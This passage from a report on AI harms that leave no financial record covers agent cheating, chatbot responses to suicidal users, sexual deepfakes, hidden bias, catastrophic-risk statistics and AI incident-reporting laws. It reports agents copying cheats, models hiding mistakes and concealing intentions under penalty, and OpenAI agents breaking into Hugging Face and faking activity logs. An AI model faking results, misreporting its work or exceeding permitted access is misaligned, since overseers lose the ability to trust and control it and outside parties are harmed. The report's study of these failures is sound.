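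Rejecting cheats was a weak remedy, since 34% of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat also cheated, even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that catches faked work but leaves it in a shared record may therefore be showing its other agents how to fake it.

Training can create a similar incentive. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI explained the notes about hiding mistakes by saying that deceptive answers had probably earned higher scores.

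### Spending without a bill

Developers do spend money on these problems, although no customer has billed them for losses. Anthropic restarted a training run after finding that a bug had caused an early version to be trained on misbehaviour that should have been reported. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when they can't finish a task, and requires staff to pause any suspicious activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. OpenAI's newest models also have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, an improvement that wasn't prompted by users complaining about losses.

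Developers have their own reasons to care about cheating. It distorts their measurements of what a model can do, and according to AISI, it badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of a laboratory's research depends on agents, faked results also harm the laboratory directly. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives another reason, which has some experimental support. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage work and fake good behaviour.

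Events in 2026 still fit the idea that spending follows visible harm. OpenAI had protections for its customers that it hadn't extended to its internal evaluations, where nobody outside would see a failure, and its early warnings in May led to little action. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the 30-minute rule came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when members of Congress were also demanding action. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because evaluators switch off safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, as AISI also did. That justifies removing the filters but doesn't justify leaving the agents unmonitored.

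So developers do invest without measurable losses to prompt them, though probably less and later than they otherwise would. It is also hard to judge how well the investment works. In experiments that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, models penalised for writing down bad intentions stopped writing them down but kept misbehaving. A falling cheating rate could mean that models cheat less or that their cheating has become harder to recognise. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it difficult for developers to train models on the test itself, but its rates include only the cheating that its method detects.

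## Harms that leave no bill: private, spread thin, or not yet happened

Most of the harms described so far eventually cost somebody money, even if the expense was recorded in the wrong place. Others never show up as an expense, such as when a chatbot answers a suicidal person badly, a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, or a scoring tool slightly lowers the scores of a whole group of people. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has caused no losses to count. Each of these harms goes uncounted for a different reason, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

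### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2025 a 29-year-old American woman died by suicide. Months later her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Nobody who might have stepped in had known about the conversation. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her friend and her human therapist had not known how serious her condition was. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

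Young people often keep such conversations private. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

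Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often these conversations go wrong. They asked how many times a year a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when an American user seeks support. No public source gives the answer, so they built it in four steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans who use any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who live in the United States (about 18%). The result rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
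2. They multiplied this by 0.15%. That is the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
3. They assumed that 60% of the responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had released and then updated a new model, GPT-5.
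4. They added up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share inadequate | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 55% of its earlier level, but total harm rose by about two-thirds because the number of relevant conversations tripled.

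The totals are much less certain than the trend in the rate. The 0.15% describes ChatGPT users worldwide in 2025, but the estimate applies it to American users of every chatbot in both years. If the true share were 0.05%, there would be 0.8 million inadequate responses in the first year and 1.3 million in the second, but the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%, because the share cancels out of the ratio.

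The share could easily be wrong by that much. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for something so rare, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had the same difficulty with a broader category. They used an AI model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Under a strict definition, which required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, 0.21% concerned mental health. Under a loose one, 4.90% did, 23 times as many. In a check against human reviewers, the classifier correctly excluded 95% of the conversations that did not concern mental health. At that rate, it would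 flag about 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health, so most of the 4.90% may be errors.

The assumption about response quality matters even more, because it determines both the level and the trend. The percentages come from OpenAI's tests, which use conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. OpenAI says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals drop to 240,000 and 400,000.

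The improvement from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. But when clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found a reduction of only 52%, which would leave 29% of responses inadequate. If we use 29% from August onwards, the 2025 total rises to roughly 5 million, and the rate falls to about 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.55. Assuming instead that ChatGPT improved as estimated and every other chatbot stayed at 60% has about the same effect. With both changes, the rate falls to about 0.8 of its 2024 level. So the rate falls even under these more pessimistic assumptions, as long as the improvement in tests also reached ordinary users. OpenAI estimates that it did, and that the rate of inadequate responses in real traffic fell by 65% after August 2025.

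Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be half or double the true figure, and that each exposure estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a 58.6% chance that exposure was growing while harm per exposure fell, and a 9.8% chance that harm per exposure was growing too. In the remaining 31.6%, the trend was too uncertain to classify.

Comparing whole years also hides a rise and fall within 2025. With the same inputs and steady growth in users, inadequate responses peaked at roughly 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, fewer than a year earlier. About four-fifths of the 2025 total came from the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

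The 12 million also includes repeat counts of the same people, because the method counts each user once a week. Someone in crisis all year counts 52 times. OpenAI treats a response as inadequate if it does not fully comply with its guidelines, whether or not it harmed anyone, and its clinicians agreed with one another on which responses were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million inadequate responses made anything worse, or how many people the adequate responses helped.

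For the same reason, dividing the two database entries for 2024 by 2.4 million doesn't give a visible share. Both entries are suicides, the kind of outcome that reaches the news. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and three are general reports, one of them based on OpenAI's own announcement. The number of individual cases therefore rose from two to six. A second catalogue, run by the OECD, had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports.

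Only the chatbot companies can see most of these conversations, and they decide how much to disclose. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy is reasonable, since a user who expects a police visit may stop confiding in anyone, but it keeps the record of these cases inside the company. OpenAI has since tried to involve parents, but an October 2026 report found that this did not work as intended, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

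Other companies disclose less. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that chatbots vary in how they detect and respond to risk, often in opaque ways, which is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT's rates apply to all of them. Character-based chatbots are a particular worry because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The closest thing to a measurable loss is a lawsuit from a bereaved family, which can sue only if it finds the transcript.

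### Sexual images made without consent

Unlike most victims of AI-assisted fraud, someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself knows at once that she never posed for it, so attribution is nearly automatic. These cases go uncounted for other reasons. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) points out that people often make and share such images without the victim's knowledge, so she may never learn that the image exists. If she does, she may tell nobody, and if she tells the police, their records may not show that the image was fake.

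Surveys suggest that the harm is common. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. Some 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, which includes abuse involving real images and threats to share them, and 30.9% of the victims had told nobody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of similar size in which 2.2% of people said that someone had generated intimate images of them.

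Children also report having their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes. UNICEF USA reports that this happened to at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the past year, and that the rate reached one child in 25 in some of them. The figures come from UNICEF household surveys, each designed to be nationally representative, which interviewed one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer in each home.

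British police records show almost no deepfake intimate image abuse. Greater Manchester Police's *Deepfake incidents since June 2025* (2026) describes a search for words such as "deepfakes", "fake" and "AI" in the force's records of shared or threatened intimate images. The search found two crimes in about seven months, in an area with nearly three million people. It would have missed a case if the officer had written "edited" or "photoshopped" instead. Dorset Police also had to search the text of its records, because it has no flag for AI. Asked for national figures in December 2025, the government replied in the Home Office's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) that information on whether such offences involved deepfakes "is not centrally held".

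Police records do include intimate-image offences as a whole. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, obtained figures from 25 forces in England and Wales, which recorded 4,058 offences in the year to June 2022 and 5,151 in the year to June 2025. West Midlands Police recorded 904 in the year to June 2025 and 709 in the eight months to February 2026, but none in either period under the new offence of creating a fake intimate image. That zero is weak evidence of how often people create such images, because Parliament passed the offence only in June 2025 and new offences can take months to come into force. Police can also record *sharing* a fake image in the same category as sharing a real one.

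A new law can quickly make a harm appear in the statistics by giving police a category to record it under. Recorded sexual offences in England and Wales rose by 11% in the year to March 2025. End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) attributes more than half of the rise, about 13,000 offences, to two crimes that Parliament had just created, one for sharing or threatening to share intimate images and one for sending unsolicited sexual pictures. The recorded increase therefore overstates any growth in the behaviour itself.

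Victims also have reasons not to go to the police. Only 4% of people who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, had also told the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police and found that most considered having a phone stolen more harmful than being shown in a sexual deepfake. They suggest that victims hesitate to report because they expect others not to take them seriously. Even reported cases may go no further. In 44% of the 904 West Midlands cases, the police had identified a suspect but the victim did not support further action. Only 20 cases led to a charge.

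Schools may hear about sexual deepfakes before the police do. In Common Sense Media's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, a survey of 1,314 American teenagers, nearly one in five said they had made sexual images with AI or knew someone who had. This figure doesn't show how many teenagers make them, because a whole class can know the same culprit. Only 20% of the teenagers had discussed the issue with a trusted adult. In England, the Department for Education's *Schools* (2025) confirms that schools don't have to report deepfake abuse to the department, so it has no national count.

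Counting the images themselves avoids relying on victims to come forward, as the Internet Watch Foundation did when it found a sharp rise in AI-generated videos of child abuse. But analysts can count only the material they can reach. Raza describes a wave of deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024 that affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and most of those images spread through encrypted messaging apps.

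### Discrimination and persuasion

People whom an algorithm treats unfairly usually notice nothing unusual. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 20% of applicants from one group and 15% of equally qualified applicants from another. Of every 100 people in the second group, the tool rejects 85, and it would have rejected 80 without bias. Bias explains 5 of the 85 rejections, or about 6%. Each rejected applicant would probably have been rejected without the bias, and nobody can tell which five would not have been.

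An applicant could hardly detect a five-point gap from her own history. To tell a 15% success rate from a 20% one with the usual statistical confidence, she would need about 470 applications, and she would have to know that the other group's rate was 20%. Someone with everyone's results could detect the gap with about 900 applicants from each group. The woman whom iTutorGroup rejected needed only two applications, because the alleged rule was an absolute age limit. A single applicant can detect a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 55, but not one that lowers their chances by five percentage points, although the second tool may affect far more people.

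The applicants who are harmed don't notice, so someone else has to make the comparison, using group statistics or paired applications that differ in only one trait. Employers and software vendors have the data for this, but little reason to look for a gap that none of their customers or applicants is complaining about. They also have a good reason not to look, since a written finding could become evidence in court.

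Persuasion is even harder for the affected person to notice. Someone who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot remembers the arguments, and the new opinion feels like her own. She might have reached it anyway. She can't tell whether the chatbot was the cause, because nobody can observe what one person would have believed without the conversation.

An experiment can measure a chatbot's effect on opinion across a group by randomly assigning people to talk to it or not. If the chatbot moves support for some policy from 50% to 52%, researchers need about 9,800 people in each group to detect the change reliably. The same shift among 10 million users would change 200,000 people's minds without any of them complaining.

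A company that relies on user ratings could mistake flattery for good service. In McBain and colleagues' survey of young people, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice.

Heavy emotional dependence is similar, because it grows over months and has no obvious date to report. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as show signs of suicidal planning. With the 900 million weekly users that NPR cites, that would be about 1.35 million people, some of whom show both signs. They may regard the attachment as a benefit, and some may be right. Discrimination doesn't have this difficulty, because a rejected applicant who saw the group figures would rarely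 be pleased with them.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

A rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system escaping human control, would cause enormous measurable losses. Until it happens, though, the loss record is empty whether the risk is large or negligible.

A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$.

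| Chance of catastrophe each year | Chance of an empty record after 4 years | Chance of an empty record after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 96% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 6% | practically 0 |

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. The chance of a harm not happening in that time is over 99% if its annual risk is 0.1%, about 96% if the risk is 1%, and about 66% if it is 10%. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should now put the chance of the higher figure at about 40%, a small drop from 50%.

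Statisticians often summarise this as the "rule of three". To be 95% confident that a risk is below $p$, one needs a clean record long enough that $(1-p)^n$ is at most 0.05, which works out at roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It would take about 300 years without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1% a year. Four such years can show only that it is below about 53%. The calculation also holds only if the risk stays the same, but AI systems change every few months, so the absence of a disaster in 2023 is weak evidence about the systems of 2027. If a disaster would kill everyone, anyone able to check the record would find that it had never happened, however high the risk was.

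Defenders who budget from past losses can be badly unprepared for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £10 billion a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the recorded loss is zero. A defender who budgeted from last year's losses would spend nothing on prevention for decades, until the catastrophe happened. Whoever could have prevented it would probably be unable to pay for the damage.

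Smaller incidents can help us estimate the risk of a catastrophe, which usually needs several things to go wrong in sequence. The annual rate of catastrophes is the number of early-stage incidents per year multiplied by the chance that any one incident escalates into a catastrophe. The number of early-stage incidents is no longer zero for AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid recorded 18 incidents of unauthorised agent behaviour between February and September 2026, none of which became a catastrophe. If those were a fair and independent sample, we could conclude only that the chance of escalation is below about 15% per incident. If it were 1%, the 18 incidents would have had a combined 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the most likely outcome would still be the one observed.

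The count of incidents is therefore useful mainly for showing whether risk is rising or falling. If incidents become ten times as common and escalation becomes no less likely, the risk is ten times as large, even though the loss record stays at zero. Estimating the chance of escalation requires other evidence, such as tests of whether safeguards hold under attack. Aviation engineers similarly calculate the probability of failure from the tested reliability of parts, because demonstrating their one-in-a-billion standard from a clean record alone would take about three billion flight hours.

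### Small or unseen?

A sceptic can object that harms like these go unmeasured because they are small. Financial losses, injuries and deaths attract attention because they matter, while researchers can always produce a large number by multiplying an uncertain percentage by a billion users. On this view, the lack of recorded losses is good evidence that little has been lost.

This is partly right. The self-harm estimate could be ten times too high, because it uses failure rates from deliberately difficult tests. Surveys can exaggerate too, as a British one on deepfakes shows. Paul's *One in four Brits 'unconcerned' about AI deepfake porn images* reports that 7% of respondents to Desroches and colleagues' survey said they had been the subject of a sexual deepfake, and 51% of those said they had told the police. Scaled up to the adult population, those answers imply 3.4 million victims and 1.7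 million reports. But Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026), using data collected by Refuge, reports that police recorded only 21,905 offences involving real or fake intimate images between July 2021 and February 2026. Some forces didn't reply, but they can't account for a gap of about 80 times.

Careless or mistaken answers from many respondents are a far more plausible explanation than the police turning away almost everyone. The 7% is about 120 people in a sample of 1,700, and the 51% is about 60 of them. If 5% of the sample had clicked without reading, their answers could explain most of the result. The 2.2% in the international survey is lower, but even fewer careless answers would distort it.

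The sceptic can infer that a harm is small from a lack of recorded losses only to the extent that a large harm would have been recorded. Large losses from bank fraud would show up in refunds and statements within weeks. But if a hiring tool with a five-point bias wrongly rejected 40,000 applicants, no more losses would be recorded than if it had rejected none. The study of one vendor's records found a shortfall of that size, and whether it counts as small depends on whether one looks at the average applicant or the total.

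One way to tell whether a count of harms is nearly complete is to search again more carefully. If the second search finds few new cases, the first missed little. Recorded intimate-image offences rose sharply when Parliament gave the police a category for them, which suggests that many cases had previously gone unrecorded. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company found four times as many exposed passwords when it improved its search method. If a count keeps growing with search effort, and not only with use of the technology, the harm is still mostly unseen.

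A survey that is too small can miss a rare harm. If a survey of 1,009 young Americans had found no one harmed by a chatbot's advice, the rule of three would put the true share below about 0.3%. The survey represents 42.8 million people, so as many as 127,000 could still have been harmed. That limit would be low enough to dismiss a minor annoyance, but not suicide.

Sometimes a good search does show less harm than people feared. The World Economic Forum's 2024 report ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk over two years, but no documented case emerged that year of a faked video deciding a major election. That absence is informative because many people were looking, and a decisive fake would have been hard to hide. It would have had to reach the public, and the candidate it attacked would have had every reason to expose it. Neither is true of a fake nude shared in a private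 group chat, so a lack of reports there is much weaker evidence that little harm occurred.

The finding covers only what the searchers could have found. Raza limits the claim to video and points to a more troubling audio case. In September 2023, a faked recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka circulated during the pre-election period when the media may not report on the campaign. No one knows whether it changed the result. If a chatbot had nudged voters in private conversations, fact-checkers would have had nothing public to debunk.

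## Incident reporting rules and public databases

Companies hold most of the records that would show what harm their AI systems do, and have little reason to search them. Governments can require them to report what they know, as they already do with airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers. The European Union and three American states have passed laws of this kind for AI, but the laws cover few developers and few kinds of harm.

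### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to *high-risk* systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. Both duties concern a *serious incident*, which leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these outcomes:

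- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 applies to almost no AI systems yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and receive some serious incident reports directly.

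California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier* models, roughly the ones that take the most computing power to train. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027, and Illinois has passed a law called SB 315. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, all three states define a critical safety incident identically. It has to be one of these:

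- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

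| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases companies that use them | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
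| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | A state office | 72 hours |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. EU reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine them. California exempts its reports from public records requests. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services sends a summary to the legislature and the governor, so outsiders may eventually see totals but not individual cases.

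### What the definitions leave out

Most of the AI harms that people are already suffering would not trigger these laws.

| Harm | EU AI Act | American state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages written with a chatbot | Probably not | Not unless one incident causes over $1 billion in damage |
| Hiring software that marks down one group | Yes from December 2027, if the bias breaks the law and the provider knows about it | No |
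| Bad advice from a chatbot before a suicide | Possibly, for the most capable models, if the developer accepts a link to the death | No |
| A fake nude of a classmate | Probably not | No |
| Theft of a model's weights | Only if serious harm follows | Only if death or injury follows |
| An agent's faked test result | Not unless serious harm follows | Not unless it meets the deception test |

The EU definition is broader mainly because it includes violations of fundamental rights. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that draft EU guidance gives the example of biased credit scoring that systematically excludes groups. But a provider can report only the bias it finds, so a software vendor that never compares its results across groups has no bias to report.

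Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The ban may reduce the number of these fake images, but it isn't a reporting duty, so it doesn't produce a count of them.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 was a test case for the American definition. It injured nobody and caused limited losses, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that the models deceived OpenAI, although it wasn't publicly known at the time whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the materially higher risk of catastrophe,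 because a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than 50 deaths.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official said California's emergency office had concluded that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR's investigation, published later that month, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the deception much harder to dispute, but the state could still say that the break-in didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

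Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers decide whether a break-in shows a higher risk before they report it, when the report should help answer that question. The answer depends on details such as how hard the test environment was to escape and what instructions the agents had. Even when developers must report, they have to include little more than the date and a short summary.

The gap in SB 53's definition has existed since the law passed in 2025, but it became a political problem only after the break-in. California has since begun to revise its approach. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).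 On 18 November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Catalogues built from the news

Public databases can record AI incidents without companies reporting them. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began working on in 2018. Editors decide whether the report describes an incident, defined as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. If it does, they add it to an existing entry or open a new one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 reports in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

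The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the news and group articles about the same event. The monitor also collects *hazards*, which are harms that could happen but haven't yet. *Whose Risks Count?* removed the hazards and duplicates and found 6,129 incidents since 2016 that came only from the monitor. The AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC, supplied another 2,872.

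An event gets into these databases only if a journalist hears about it and thinks it is news. A fatal crash is more likely to be reported than a harm that builds up over months. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. Large companies also get more coverage, since the same mistake is a bigger story at Google than at a small software firm.

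The editors must also decide how many incidents a story contains. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty software came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident for the whole scandal or one for every family. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad answer.

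Counting cases instead of entries can greatly change a total. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases from the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, because some entries described whole groups of users. The researchers treat recorded harm as a minimum for the true figure. This works well for investigated deaths, but less well for a database that accepts allegations.

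### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred.

Researchers used AI models to sort 9,001 incidents and the risks disclosed in 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

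| Did filings mention the incident's type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They omitted the risk in 42% of fraud and manipulation cases, probably because the losses fall mostly on the victims.

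Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 62% of system failures and 1% of social harms. Randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents changed these figures to 54% and 29%, so the gap does not simply reflect some companies disclosing more than others. This pattern fits the idea that companies report harms that can cost them money, although the study could not observe the costs.

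Companies are disclosing more. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it was still 96% for social harms from 2024 onwards. Some of the improvement may come from companies adopting standard wording. *Whose Risks Count?* cites cybersecurity research in which companies' warnings were associated with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011. After that, companies mentioned the risk whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less informative.

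Filings also change little after an incident. If the risk was already in the filings, 88% of incidents led to no change in the text or only a general one. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

The 50% figure for undisclosed incidents depends heavily on the method. Counting any mention of harm from AI as a match would have lowered it to 26%, and a stricter comparison of the text would have raised it. The study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The incidents also come from the same news-based catalogues. Filings describe possible harms rather than how often they occurred, so even complete disclosure wouldn't produce a count of harms.

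### Do reporting duties work?

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and railways, to report incidents that seriously disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks sent 22 freedom of information requests and found 30 cybersecurity reports for 2024. In the year to August 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre handled 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant. On those figures, about two-thirds of serious incidents were missing from the mandatory reports.

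The true gap could be smaller or larger. The two periods overlap by only eight months, and the centre also deals with organisations the rules don't cover. But the 30 reports include repeats, since five came from Scottish health boards affected by the same breach at one supplier. The rules also don't cover most espionage, because it rarely disrupts a service.

Operators often report late, too. The Scottish Government received 20 reports of all kinds in 2024, 11 of them after the 72-hour limit. The health department in England received reports of five ransomware attacks but had no information on how the attackers got in. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require a first notification within 24 hours and extend the rules to events capable of causing harm.

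*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under US laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report them even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%, so a small change to a definition mattered about as much as having the law.

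In medicine, many side effects go unreported even though companies have a legal duty to report problems. Wei and Heim cite an analysis in which device manufacturers, which have such a duty, submitted 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American system for problems with drugs and medical devices. Doctors and patients mostly report by choice, and regulators have long known that these reports cover only a small fraction of side effects.

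Drug regulators can still learn from incomplete reports by comparing proportions. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports about one drug mention liver damage (10%), compared with 200 of the 10,000 reports about all other drugs (2%). Liver damage is five times as common in the first drug's reports. If doctors report one reaction in 20 whatever the drug, the missing reports don't change that ratio. The method fails if publicity leads doctors to report one drug's liver problems more often. AI has no shared complaint system, but one could show whether self-harm comes up unusually often in complaints about a particular chatbot.

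The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, chose NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who made it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some about dangers that no other source had revealed.

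Near misses matter because they are much more common than accidents, up to 300 times as common by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. A law that requires reports only after a death or injury therefore misses most of the available warnings. However, the number of reported near misses doesn't measure how often they happen, because reporting them is voluntary.

The aviation model has not transferred well to other industries. American railways have a similar confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined and some later left. AI developers may be just as reluctant to join, since they compete fiercely and already share little technical information. Wei and Heim also point out that unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

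### Why companies keep quiet

A company that documents how its AI hurt someone may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this is why companies have not shared incidents as the AI Incident Database was meant to encourage. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

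The penalty for not reporting an incident can be smaller than the expected legal cost of reporting it. Suppose that reporting raises a company's chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by 5 percentage points, an expected cost of $5 million. SB 53's penalties go up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The company would do better financially to say nothing, even if it were certain to be caught. The calculation changes if a cover-up would drive away customers or make a jury angrier.

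Confidentiality reduces only some of this risk. California's exemption from public records requests keeps the report from journalists, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's own documents in court. The aviation scheme goes further by protecting the individual from the regulator. Extending that protection to companies could deprive injured people of the evidence they need to win compensation. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies responsible, because a scheme that tries to do both tends to deter reports.

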